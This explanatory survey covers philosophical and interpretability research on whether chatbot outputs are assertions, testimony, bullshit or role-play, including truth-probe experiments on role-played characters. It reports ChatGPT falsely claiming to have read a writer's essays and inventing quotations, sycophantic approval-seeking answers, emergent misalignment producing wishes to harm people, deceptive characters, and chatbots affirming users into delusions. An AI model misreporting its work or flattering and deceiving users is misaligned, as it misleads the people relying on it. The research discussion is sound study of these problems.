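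Butlin and Viebahn compare this with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer responds to its poor record, but it seems wrong to say that the complaints punish it or that its readings are assertions. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something for losing credibility to be bad for it.

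A man who cares nothing for his reputation can still assert things, which is consistent with the argument because losing people's trust harms him whether he minds or not. Sooner or later he will need someone to believe him. A company might withdraw a chatbot that nobody trusts, but it is not obvious that this would harm the chatbot. The argument applies only to current systems and would fail if models turned out to have interests of their own.

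### Assertions on someone else's behalf

Even if a chatbot cannot assert anything, a person or company may assert something through it. This is called proxy assertion, and the words can come from another person or a machine. Philip Nickel, who proposed this account of machine speech in 2013, compares it to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour, where the father is responsible for what she says. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel describe a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. The department makes the claims in the notices because it takes responsibility for them.

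Williams and Bayne doubt that chatbots generally speak on someone's behalf. When a student asks a general-purpose chatbot about bridge cables, no one has chosen the answer or agreed in advance to stand behind it, so it is unclear whom the chatbot would be speaking for.

They also take up a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out another person's script only conveys that person's assertion. A spokesperson who is free to choose her words makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, and others can sanction her if she gets it wrong. If chatbots are like the script reader, the account treats them much like talking clocks and ignores what is distinctive about them. If they are like the spokesperson, they need all the abilities that critics say they lack.

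These are good reasons not to treat every chatbot reply as a proxy assertion, but they matter less when a company puts a chatbot on its help page. A customer mainly needs someone to take responsibility for the reply, and the company can do that even if the chatbot is only a channel. The company does take a larger risk than it would with an older system, such as a railway departure board, whose software is designed to put known data into words. With a chatbot, it commits itself to sentences that none of its staff has chosen.

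### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne think that proxy assertion leaves out too much of what chatbots can do. They also reject the view, which the next section covers, that users only make believe that chatbots assert. They instead compare chatbots to young children. If someone asks a toddler what she did today and she says "zoo!", she has done something like asserting that she went to the zoo. But she may not fully understand the word, and she has little idea of what her listener knows. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, by analogy with a child who can take a few unsteady steps but cannot yet walk.

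They argue that chatbots are also proto-asserters, but with a different mix of abilities from toddlers. A chatbot may understand many words better than a toddler does and follow the norms of assertion more closely, although they think it plausible that toddlers are closer to full assertion overall. The self-cleaning thermometer is not a proto-asserter, because it cannot defend its readings or switch from reporting to joking.

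Green and Michel object that promising, betting and asserting do not come in degrees. Williams and Bayne reply that children develop the abilities behind assertion gradually, so there is probably no precise moment when a child becomes able to assert. They seem right about the abilities. But someone often has to be responsible for a particular statement, and a toddler has parents who can correct what it says. Calling a chatbot a proto-asserter describes what it can do but doesn't identify who should answer for its statements.

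### Indifference to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, think that "lying" and "hallucinating" are both the wrong words for a chatbot's errors. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar wants to conceal the truth, while a bullshitter is trying neither to report it nor to conceal it. In a passage that also appears in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt says the bullshitter hides how little he cares whether what he says is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that speech is bullshit if it is indifferent to truth in this way, and that ChatGPT's output is indifferent to truth, so its true statements are bullshit as well as its false ones.

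Unlike fiction, bullshit passes for sincere speech, and it may still count as assertion. A job applicant who bluffs through a question about the firm's history, without caring whether her answer is right, still makes assertions. *The Polite Liar* describes chatbots in much this way.

The main reply is that the argument describes pretraining better than the finished product. When developers train a model for correctness, the truth of an answer affects whether the model learns to give it. Butlin and Viebahn therefore allow that such a model's outputs may have a descriptive function. *The Polite Liar* (2025) counters that training on human preferences rewards answers that please people. A model with no access to a user's calendar may still state that a meeting is at 3 p.m., because people like to get an answer. Stone and Stojnić likewise cite evidence that non-expert raters often prefer a convincing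 answer that supports a user's mistake to one that disappoints the user.

Both sides are right, but about different kinds of training. A model penalised for wrong answers to checkable questions becomes more responsive to truth, while one rewarded for approval may become less so. Tests can measure this difference, but calling everything a model produces "bullshit" obscures it. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, criticise the word as a metaphor, along with "hallucination" and "confabulation".

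### Whether generated text is testimony

People who rely on testimony believe something because someone has told them it. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a post on the forum LessWrong, TsviBT (2025) argues that readers want access to the thinking behind a text as well as to its words. TsviBT argues that text from a language model does not have that kind of thinking behind it, and concludes that people should not share it as though someone had written it.

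The post gives several practical reasons. People who assert things in public stake some of their reputation on them, and others can ask what they meant or how they know. Readers can also trace claims to their origin. If Bob and Carol both accuse Alice of something they heard from Eve, there is only one witness. A language model blends its sources into what looks like general agreement, so readers cannot trace its claims this way. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, similarly warns that large-scale text generation can erode accountability and obscure who wrote what.

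The strongest objection in the comments is that people value much writing for the information it gives about the world, regardless of who or what wrote it. One commenter compares two imaginary posts. The first gives an easily checked 2,000-digit counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple arithmetic procedure. The second collects Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. If a language model turned out to have written both posts, the accounts would be worthless, but the counterexample would be as valuable as before.

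A partial answer in TsviBT's post is that people cannot easily check most of what others tell them. But we can also rely on a source without checking it or treating it as a witness, as we do with thermometers, because it has been accurate before. A chatbot with a good record on one kind of question can be useful in the same way, though that record may be weak evidence of its accuracy on other kinds.

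Other commenters dispute the claim that no mind behind the text is carrying out investigations. One points out that GPT-5 could already write code, look things up and correct itself during a task. TsviBT replies that the post refers to the kind of investigation that produces new and interesting concepts. This makes the claim much narrower than the original wording suggests.

Another commenter observes that almost the same complaint would apply to someone who hired a human ghostwriter. This supports the post's practical advice and makes it less dependent on what models are like inside. According to a further comment, even if language models have minds, their text is not the testimony of the person who posts it. That person can still add their own testimony. Someone who writes "I asked a model to summarise this report, and I have checked the summary against the original" has vouched for the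 summary, and readers can hold them responsible for its accuracy.

### Who claimed what in one wrong answer

In June 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation with ChatGPT that Stone and Stojnić discuss at length. She had given it links to her essays and asked it to help her choose which to send to a literary agent. When she asked whether it was actually reading them, it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word," and presented lines as quotations from one. Those lines were not in the essay, and ChatGPT had not retrieved the text.

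Stone and Stojnić would call the reply a false statement about what ChatGPT was doing, whether or not ChatGPT itself claimed anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to say that the reply was neither true nor false, and that Guinzburg supplied the meaning that misled her. Butlin and Viebahn would deny that ChatGPT asserted it, because ChatGPT had nothing to lose by being wrong, and Tiehen would deny it because ChatGPT could not form intentions about her beliefs. Williams and Bayne could call it a proto-assertion by ChatGPT. Hicks and colleagues would say that ChatGPT was bullshitting, and would have been even if the quotations had been right. TsviBT would say that nobody told Guinzburg anything, though she did ask follow-up questions, as one would with a witness, and some of the replies were also invented.

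It is harder to say whether OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, claimed that ChatGPT had read the essays. A company does not obviously stand behind everything its general-purpose chatbot produces, although the case for attributing this claim to OpenAI is stronger than usual because the reply described what the company's own product was doing. The proxy account applies more clearly to a railway company that uses the same model on its help page. If the page wrongly told a passenger that her ticket was refundable, the railway would have made that claim, even if the model cannot assert anything.

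## Chatbot conversation as make-believe

Someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of Burkina Faso will probably learn that it is Ouagadougou, even if the chatbot cannot assert anything and no company vouches for the answer. Fictionalists explain this by saying the person is playing a game of make-believe in which a speaker has answered the question. The person can still learn from the game, provided the system is reliable.

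### Mallory's fictionalism

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) starts from the fact that most theories of meaning imply that a chatbot's outputs are meaningless, yet people treat them as language and learn from them. Mallory wants to explain both facts without revising the theories. The theories imply that the outputs are meaningless either because the system has no intention to communicate, because it cannot choose to follow or break a convention, or because it lacks the right causal links to the things its words name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have since defended the first of these reasons.

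Mallory draws on Walton's idea of a prop. If an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience will imagine a dagger, whatever the farmer who grew the banana intended. Similarly, a chatbot's text can prompt users to imagine that someone is speaking to them, although nobody intended to say anything. He calls such text literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful.

Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It played a psychotherapist called DOCTOR, repeating people's statements back to them and asking how they felt. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of "powerful delusional thinking". Mallory doubts this, because if she had believed that DOCTOR was a person, she should also have believed that she was among the first humans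 to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching it off at night. More likely, she was typing about private matters and did not want a colleague to watch. People can respond emotionally to something without believing it, as they do when they cry at plays.

In this account, the character is distinct from the software. ELIZA generated the lines, and DOCTOR was the character who spoke them in the game. Siri has remained the same character while the software behind it has changed.

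Mallory explains how people can learn about the world from a game by using Walton's distinction between playing for the sake of the story and playing to learn about the prop. Someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites listeners to imagine Italy as a boot, but only to tell them where the town is. Mallory argues that people often use chatbots in this second way, as they do pocket calculators. A calculator does not know arithmetic, but users treat the marks on its display as the answer to a question, though they would read the same marks as letters if they were turning it upside down to spell words. They can trust the answer because the display reliably matches the result of a correct calculation. A Ouija board can also be a prop in a game of questions and answers, but nothing connects its answers to the facts.

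Suppose someone then tells a friend, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm." According to Mallory, this is literally false because Siri does not say anything, but the friend can drop the pretence and keep the information about the film. Similarly, when a default assistant answers that Ouagadougou is the capital, it asserts this within the game. Whether the user should believe the answer is a separate question that depends on the system's data and design, and Mallory offers no general rule for deciding it.

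Mallory defends this account as the best explanation of what users do, since they either believe they are talking to an agent, which would mean delusion on a huge scale, or make believe that they are. But many people may do neither, and instead rely on a chatbot's words as they rely on a thermometer, which people normally read without believing or imagining that it is speaking. Mallory could call this make-believe too, as he does with calculators, but then the term covers almost any use of an instrument to answer a question. And if the words have their ordinary meaning because of their history, as Stone and Stojnić argue, users don't need a pretence to make sense of them.

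### Ruyant on what a language model represents

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Scientists use models, such as the equations for a pendulum, to draw conclusions about something else, which philosophers call the model's target. Ruyant asks what a language model's target is and tries three kinds of theory.

According to content theories, a model represents what it resembles. A language model might then represent the structure of a language. There is some evidence of this resemblance, since researchers have found parts of BERT-type models that track grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its object. But a language model also stores facts that people don't need to know to speak English, such as that astronomers stopped classifying Pluto as a planet in 2006, and developers deliberately change the model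 further in post-training. Ruyant concludes that the whole model resembles, at best, a mixture of grammar, facts, habits and design aims, which is too vague to be a target of representation.

According to intention theories, a model's users decide what it represents. In one version, users suppose that the model resembles its target in particular respects. Users of a language model could not say which respects, because training sets its billions of parameters automatically and nobody fully understands them. In another version, users interpret only the model's inputs and outputs. If a language model continues "Venus is a" with "planet", a user could take the output to stand for a kind of astronomical object or for an English word.

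Ruyant thinks that users who take the model to stand for the object are misusing it, like someone who tries to find their way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon. The map still represents Lisbon, whatever that person intends. He therefore also rejects intention theories, because such misuse would be impossible if users' intentions determined what a model represents.

He gives three reasons to think that the target is linguistic. First, some tokens are only fragments of words, as when a model splits "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and a fragment can stand for part of a word but not for part of a thing. Second, developers train the models on texts, not on direct data about the world. Third, developers call them models of language.

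That leaves norm theories, on which a model represents the things that people can appropriately use it to draw conclusions about. Makers, institutions or established practice can set these norms. The makers of language models filter the training data, using sources such as Wikipedia as a standard of quality and excluding texts that contain insults or sexual words. In post-training, they add people's judgements of which replies are good. Ruyant concludes that a language model represents "a certain class of appropriate linguistic production". The makers constructed this class for their own purposes, so it is not a natural class like the well-formed sentences of English.

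### An imagined text

A physicist can apply the pendulum equations to a real pendulum or to one she has imagined. Similarly, someone could use a language model to predict how an existing text continues, but people rarely do. When a user asks a chatbot a question, no reply exists yet to predict. The user is working out how a conversation of the appropriate kind would go. Ruyant therefore considers the text imagined.

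The text can still be about real things. A chatbot's description of Venus can be about the real planet. Similarly, a tenant can compose a letter in her head to a real landlord about a real leak before she has written to anyone.

The imagined text becomes a real one when a person adopts it. Ruyant compares this to engineers who use a mechanical model to imagine a bridge, which remains a fiction until somebody builds it. A generated essay becomes a real essay when a student hands it in, and generated code becomes a real program when a programmer puts it into a product. The student or programmer is then its author and is responsible for it.

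This works well for essays and code, but less well for answers that people simply believe. If a passenger walks to platform 4 because a chatbot named it, she acts on the answer without publishing or signing anything. On Ruyant's account, she has probably misused the model by treating it as a source of information about trains, and no one has made a claim to her. That seems harsh, since this is one of the most common uses of chatbots.

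Ruyant accepts that his view is critical of current products. He suggests that chatbots should speak as fictional human characters, because the label "AI assistant" hides the fiction. Patients might be offended if a medical chatbot presented itself as an invented human doctor. He thinks they would be right to object, but that an "AI doctor" is just as fictional and easier to believe in.

### The comparison with calculators

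Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism ignores the difference between an advanced chatbot and a calculator. Mallory agrees that better technology makes chatbots more convincing, but says this doesn't make them more real, just as modern video-game characters are no more real than Pac-Man for having more expressive faces. Williams and Bayne reply that language models are actually closer than calculators to having a human-like ability to use language, not just closer in appearance.

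They add that Mallory compares chatbots with scientific models, which he also describes as games of make-believe. If all scientific models and theories are fictional in that sense, calling chatbots fictional speakers no longer distinguishes them from literal speakers.

The calculator objection shows that fictionalism is incomplete more than that it is wrong. A fictionalist can say that the speaker is imaginary and still accept that the software behind one character can do far more than the software behind another. But Mallory's case for the pretence depends on what chatbots lack, so evidence that they have something like beliefs or intentions would weaken that case. He limits the theory to the chatbots that existed when he wrote and allows that it might not be needed for later systems.

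### Models trained on more than text

Ruyant limits his conclusion to systems not trained on direct data about the world, and he excludes image and speech recognition from his analysis. This is a serious limit because the leading chatbots now process images and sound as well as text. Developers also train them on tasks with checkable results, such as writing code that must pass tests, and let them use tools.

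Ruyant says that a system trained on data about molecules represents molecules. By the same reasoning, a model trained on photographs and the results of program tests should represent, at least in part, what the photographs show and what the programs do. He describes image generators as models of images, so he might answer that a photograph is itself a representation. This answer is harder to give for a failed test, because the failure is a direct effect of what the program did.

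His other two reasons for a purely linguistic target are weaker. The syllables in a newspaper don't stand for parts of things either, but the newspaper still reports on the world. The name "language model" reflects how the technology began and is poor evidence of what current products are for.

Ruyant's theory also gives truth a larger role than he does. If makers' norms determine which texts are appropriate, and makers reward correct answers, then correctness is one of those norms. Ruyant includes factual constraints among those that define the class, but he also writes that a model's tendency to confabulate is not a defect. An invented citation is surely a bad example of the kind of answer the makers wanted. A fictionalist can therefore call the reply an imagined text and still count it as a mistake within the game.

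### What can correct an answer

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, leaves open whether a model's words have meaning and asks what could correct them if they were wrong. For Reynolds, the answer depends on the whole arrangement that produces an output, including the model, the prompt and any records, tools, sensors or human reviewers used for the task. The arrangement's truth-tracking profile lists these sources and checks and describes how they affect one another.

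An arrangement has what Reynolds calls corrective control if it can detect and repair a fresh error. This requires five things:

- Information about the relevant facts reaches the arrangement.
- The arrangement can register a mismatch between those facts and its output.
- The check does not simply repeat the original error.
- The mismatch is specific enough to act on.
- The arrangement can change its output for the better in time.

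A thermometer with a separate monitor for faulty readings may meet the first four conditions, but it fails the fifth if everyone ignores the monitor's alerts.

Reynolds uses these conditions to explain what training on checkable tasks achieves. During training, the tests can detect a model's errors and change its later outputs. The model keeps the effects of those corrections after training ends, but it no longer has the tests. For example, a model that learned arithmetic with a checker still has no access to today's sales figures. So this kind of training is a problem for Ruyant's claim that models represent only text, but it does not give the finished chatbot a way to learn new facts.

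The same sentence can deserve very different levels of trust depending on its source. "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" may come from a calibrated laboratory instrument with a log of its checks, or from a model trained on many similar sentences. The sentence has the same meaning and truth conditions in both cases, but when it comes from the model, nothing about the sample affected the number.

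Reynolds sees this as extending fictionalism, not refuting it. The same string of words can be correct in the game, false about the world and effective as an artefact, a thing people use. Suppose a user asks for a roadside notice and the chatbot writes, "The bridge is closed until June." This is correct in the game because it is what a competent assistant would write. If engineers reopened the bridge last week, the sentence is false. If the user puts it beside the road and drivers turn back, it is effective as a notice.

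Putting the notice up doesn't change its words, but it may create new ways to correct them. A driver who can see traffic on the bridge can complain, and the council can call the engineers. It is more useful for users to ask which standard matters for their purpose, and who or what would catch an error, than to ask whether the text is fiction.

Reynolds's account also differs from the claim by Hicks and colleagues that chatbots are bullshitters. Reynolds thinks the problem is that the relevant facts cannot reach the output, not that the system has the wrong attitude to them. If Reynolds is right, a search tool should help with medical questions that published guidelines can answer, but much less with questions that depend on a patient's current condition, for which a measuring tool should help more. Researchers could test these predictions, but Reynolds has tried the method of comparison only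 on simulated data, so the five conditions are a sensible checklist whose predictive value is still unknown.

### Models that play a character

Mallory and Ruyant hold that the user does the imagining, while other theories describe the model as playing a part. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to an actor in improvised theatre. Before the conversation, developers insert a hidden text that introduces a helpful assistant, much like the opening of a script, and the model continues it in character.

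Unlike an actor with a script, the model does not settle on one character in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A fair player chooses an object at the start, but a chatbot will usually just give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. Similarly, many characters may be consistent with a conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues hold that there is no true voice behind these characters.

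On this view, the assistant answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France because a knowledgeable assistant would say that. The theory also distinguishes three kinds of false answer. The model may be playing an honest person whose information is out of date, for example if it was trained before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, has no access to news, and says that France are the champions. It may instead make something up, or play a character who deceives people.

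Users can sometimes tell these cases apart by repeating the question. Made-up answers tend to vary, while the outdated answer about France stays the same. A deceptive character may also answer one person consistently, but its lies depend on what each person already knows. If a chatbot plays a dishonest car dealer, it will lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. A user can expose the lies by playing both buyers in separate conversations. Repeating the question is less useful at low temperature settings, where made-up answers also tend to stay the same.

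Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models before post-training, and they were unsure how well the metaphor would apply afterwards. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend it to finished assistants. In their view, a model learns to simulate many personas in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Each training example works roughly like evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is:

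> P(character | reply) ∝ P(character) × P(reply | character)

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then sometimes answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. For example, one answer stated that the United States had 38 states. To see how this could happen, suppose the model initially assigns a 1% chance to the Assistant being a Victorian. Suppose also that a Victorian would use the old name half the time, and a modern speaker one time in a thousand. (These numbers are made up.) After one training example that uses the old name, the weights are 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for the Victorian and 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 for the modern speaker, so the chance of a Victorian rises to about 83%.

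Marks and colleagues think it would go too far to treat all post-training as updating of this kind, but the idea explains another odd result. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests may then express a wish to harm people. This does not happen if the requests explicitly ask for insecure code, presumably because the code then shows only that the Assistant follows instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

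Their theory separates two sources of error in a factual answer. When a character in a novel says water boils at 50°C, the author may not know better or may want the character to be wrong. Marks and colleagues think a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" is like the author who doesn't know better. The answer about 38 states looks more like the deliberate error, since the model had almost certainly learned that there are now 50. A search tool might not correct that kind of error, because the model doesn't lack information.

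### Whether the Assistant is only a role

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks "role-play" is the wrong word for what the default assistant does. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes him as saying, in a Twitter debate, that Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". An actor can play a chess champion in a film without being good at chess, but a program that plays like a champion in every game really has that skill. The default assistant might similarly have the traits it displays.

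Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers behind the persona selection model, replied that the same model can write John F. Kennedy's side of a transcript, including the line "I was born in 1917." It would be odd to say that the model realises Kennedy. If writing Kennedy's lines is only role-play, Chalmers has to explain why writing the Assistant's lines is different.

Research on models' internal workings gives each side some support. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on third-person stories about human characters and found that the characters' traits could transfer to the Assistant. This suggests that models represent the Assistant partly the way they represent people in stories. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared the default Assistant with 275 other roles in three models. Marks and colleagues report that it placed the Assistant close to helpful human professionals and that this pattern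 was already present before post-training.

Other results suggest that the Assistant is more than one role among many. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examined a model from Google's Gemma family and found that four role-play personas kept a core of features associated with the Assistant, while characters in stories lacked it. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models play characters from 40 books and scripts. At each of 3,846 decisions, it compared the character's action with what the model did without the persona. In about three-quarters of the decisions, the model's default was something the character might do, and where they differed, the model was more cautious. So a model's usual tendencies persist when it plays someone else. Chalmers could use these results to answer Lindsey, although a default can persist without being a real agent.

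In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes what we talk to as a quasi-agent, a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. He does not claim that there is a full-blown mind behind the answers. A quasi-agent quasi-believes a claim if its behaviour makes sense on the interpretation that it believes the claim. An assistant that names Paris as the capital of France, and plans a trip accordingly, quasi-believes that Paris is the capital. If it gets a fact wrong, the user can correct it, but only in that conversation.

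Congdon (2025) points out in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that, in Chalmers's terms, ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to learn more about the people it talked to. The notion seems too broad to distinguish ELIZA from a modern chatbot. Williams and Bayne make a similar complaint about Mallory and calculators. Chalmers's terms are still useful for discussing what a chatbot will do without first settling whether it has a mind. But they don't help a user decide whether to believe an answer, because a system can quasi-believe something false.

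### Users drawn into the story

Mallory accepts that not every user is playing a game. Someone who argues with a Twitter bot, believing it is a person, is mistaken. Others know they are talking to a chatbot but still come to believe a false story they have built up with it.

*YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), an article in *Narrative Inquiry*, examines such cases. It describes a pattern called affirmative narration, which keeps users engaged and persuades them that the chatbot is useful. Three mechanisms support this pattern. The dialogue leads the user to see the chatbot as an intelligent and reliable character. It draws on masterplots, story templates that recur throughout a culture. And it uses the characters and plots to both affirm and isolate the user.

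The case studies range from *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023 to users' delusions and suicides after long interactions with chatbots. The sources also include a medical report of psychosis associated with AI and several lawsuits against OpenAI.

Shanahan and colleagues also discuss the Bing conversations, in which the chatbot declared its love for a user. They note that training data contains many love triangles, so a model with a suitable prompt will play the rejected lover. The same process could explain how a masterplot takes over a longer conversation. If a user suspects he has made a great discovery, a line from a story about an unrecognised genius fits as the next reply. His excited response then makes the rest of that story more likely.

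Reynolds's conditions help explain why such a conversation is hard to correct from within. The user takes the chatbot's praise as confirmation, but the praise depends on what the user has already said, so it is not an independent check. Friends or colleagues could provide one, so the isolation that the *Narrative Inquiry* article describes is especially worrying.

These cases show that make-believe does not fully explain how people use chatbots. A user who tells his family that he has made a great discovery is no longer pretending, and he needs to know whether the claim is true, even if it fits the story. But case studies cannot show how common this is, and a person may have been ill before the conversations began. The lawsuits contain unproven allegations.

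The article concludes that language models are a genre of narrative media and that people need a new kind of literacy to use them. Ruyant's proposal to make the fiction more obvious might help but may not be enough. Character.AI's users chat with openly invented characters, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle lawsuits over suicides and other harms to teenagers.

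## How models represent truth while playing a role

A language model can state that the Earth orbits the Sun and then, playing Aristotle, assert that the Sun orbits the Earth. If it resembles a novelist writing a character's lines, as the persona selection model suggests, it should still represent Aristotle's claim as false while writing it. If the role affects more than the words it writes, the model may represent the claim as true while it plays Aristotle.

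Asking the model does not settle this, because it may answer in character. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes three ways researchers measure a model's confidence. They ask it for a percentage, repeat a question and count how often each answer comes back, or read the probability of the word "True" when the prompt asks whether a statement is true or false. All three depend on what the model writes or is likely to write, so a model that plays Aristotle well should also report Aristotle's confidence. Some researchers therefore look at activations, the numbers a model computes internally while producing its next token.

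### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a simple classifier that separates true statements from false ones using only a model's activations. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) built their probe in four steps, mainly for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

1. They took 800 true and 800 false statements from a collection that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had published. It includes simple claims such as "The city of Bokaro is in India."
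2. They gave each statement to the model and recorded the activations at its last token, at one of the model's layers (the successive stages of its calculation). In this model, each layer produces a list of 8,192 numbers for every token.
3. They fitted a logistic regression, which learns how much weight to give each number so that true statements get high scores and false ones get low scores.
4. They rescaled the scores so that the average false statement is at 0 and the average true one at 1.

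If x₁, x₂ and so on are the activations, w₁, w₂ and so on the weights, and b a constant, the raw score s and the probability that the statement is true are

> s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b
>
> P(true) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

and the rescaled score is

> (s − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

Suppose, for illustration, that false statements have an average raw score of −3 and true ones an average of 2. A statement with a raw score of −1 then gets (−1 + 3) / (2 + 3) = 0.4, slightly closer to the false average than to the true one.

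A probe could do well on such statements just by learning to associate Bokaro with India. *Represented but misread* (2026), which uses the same collection, therefore also tests probes on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China."

When Sturgeon and colleagues tried their probe on new statements in chat format, it scored a random true statement above a random false one 92% of the time. At least for facts the model has learned, this is evidence against the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that nothing inside a model separates true continuations from false ones. The model might still not use this difference when it writes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this by shifting a model's activations in the direction that a probe associates with truth. Directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident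 in correct answers, while a direction common to all kinds made it slightly worse. So models seem to use some, but not all, of what probes detect.

### Fifteen historical characters

Sturgeon and colleagues had models play 15 characters. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as an Athenian chronicler and a 1930s radio engineer. For each character, another language model wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Since both sets are false, a role that changes only the model's words should affect the probe scores of both sets equally.

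They induced the characters in four ways:

- **System prompt:** an instruction at the start describes the character's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- **Examples in the prompt:** up to 32 questions and answers give facts about the character's life without naming the character.
- **Fine-tuning:** the model trains further on 300 answers written in character.
- **Open Character Training:** the model trains to prefer answers that fit a short written account of the character's voice and worldview, and then trains on self-descriptions in the character's voice.

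For comparison, the researchers trained Llama on bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes harmful behaviour in other areas. Llama then gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions, up from none. The study's test statements covered 13 categories, from Holocaust denial to plain facts.

The models took on the characters. With a system prompt, Llama identified itself as the character every time, and after fine-tuning it did so 98% of the time. With 32 examples in the prompt, it did so about half the time, mostly when the character was a famous person.

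Sturgeon and colleagues also tested how firmly the models held to the false claims. In one test, they inserted a claim as the model's own earlier answer, then objected, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. Another model judged the replies.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score | Claims defended | Later reasoning fits the claim |
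|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model fine-tuned on in-character answers sounded like Darwin but readily gave up Darwin's mistakes, often without dropping the character. It wasn't agreeing with every objection, since it defended 64.9% of the true statements that its characters would have accepted. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play is shallow, while emergent misalignment changes what the model represents as true. More training does not explain the difference. An Ada Lovelace character trained on as many examples as the misaligned model defended 3.3% of its false claims, while the misaligned model defended 45.8%.

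The rows of the table are not fully comparable. The 0.124 for character training is how much the believed falsehoods rose relative to the rejected ones at layer 30. In chat format, the original probe did no better than chance around that layer, so layer 56 is a better choice. There, the relative rise is 0.201 for character training, while fine-tuning on in-character answers produces no rise. The size of the character training effect depends heavily on the method. It is 0.04 with the original model's probe and scale, and 0.39 with the original probe rescaled for the trained model.

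The 0.28 for emergent misalignment is an average over two categories, denial of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. False statements of plain fact rose by only 0.01. The 56% covers all 13 categories, and the model also defended false claims about plain facts at a high rate. It had become more likely to defend falsehoods in general, including many that its activations still marked as false. A model's refusal to back down from a claim is therefore weak evidence that it represents the claim as true.

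### The protection gap

A further result complicates the finding that role-play is shallow. Playing a character lowered the probe scores of all kinds of statement, true and false, but it lowered those of the character's own false beliefs least. Sturgeon and colleagues call the difference a protection gap:

> protection gap = change for believed falsehoods − change for rejected falsehoods

With a system prompt, for example, the scores of believed falsehoods fell by 0.91 at layer 30 and those of rejected falsehoods by 1.88, a gap of 0.97. These are raw scores, so they can't be compared with the rises in the table. At layer 56, the gap was between 0.46 and 0.93 for the four methods, and with a system prompt or fine-tuning it was positive for all 15 characters. Even a prompt therefore changes the model's internal representations as well as its words.

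The gap does not mean that the model comes to represent the character's beliefs as true. After fine-tuning, falsehoods that the character believed scored 0.43 on the scale from 0 to 1, while truths that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. Fine-tuning had raised the score of these falsehoods by only 0.05, from about 0.38. The probe probably responds in part to how plausible a statement sounds, and old scientific theories sound plausible.

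Some of the gap also has little to do with the character. When Sturgeon and colleagues replaced the 32 biographical examples with encyclopedia facts about subjects such as Antarctica, Llama still showed a gap of about 0.35, compared with 0.67 for facts from other characters' lives and 0.88 for the character's own biography. In a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, only the character's own biography produced a positive gap, so the effect was more specific to the character in Qwen than in Llama.

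If a model fully adopted Darwin's outlook, it would also treat modern truths as less true when he would have rejected them. Character training had this effect, but prompts and ordinary fine-tuning did not. The character-trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a second probe to distinguish falsehoods a character would have believed from those the character would have rejected. It was right 95% of the time, and the direction it used was almost unrelated to the truth probe's. So the model seems to represent what people of a period would have believed separately from what is true. This is perhaps the study's best evidence for the role-play view, because a novelist needs the same two kinds of knowledge to write a convincing Victorian.

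### Conversations that reverse the scores

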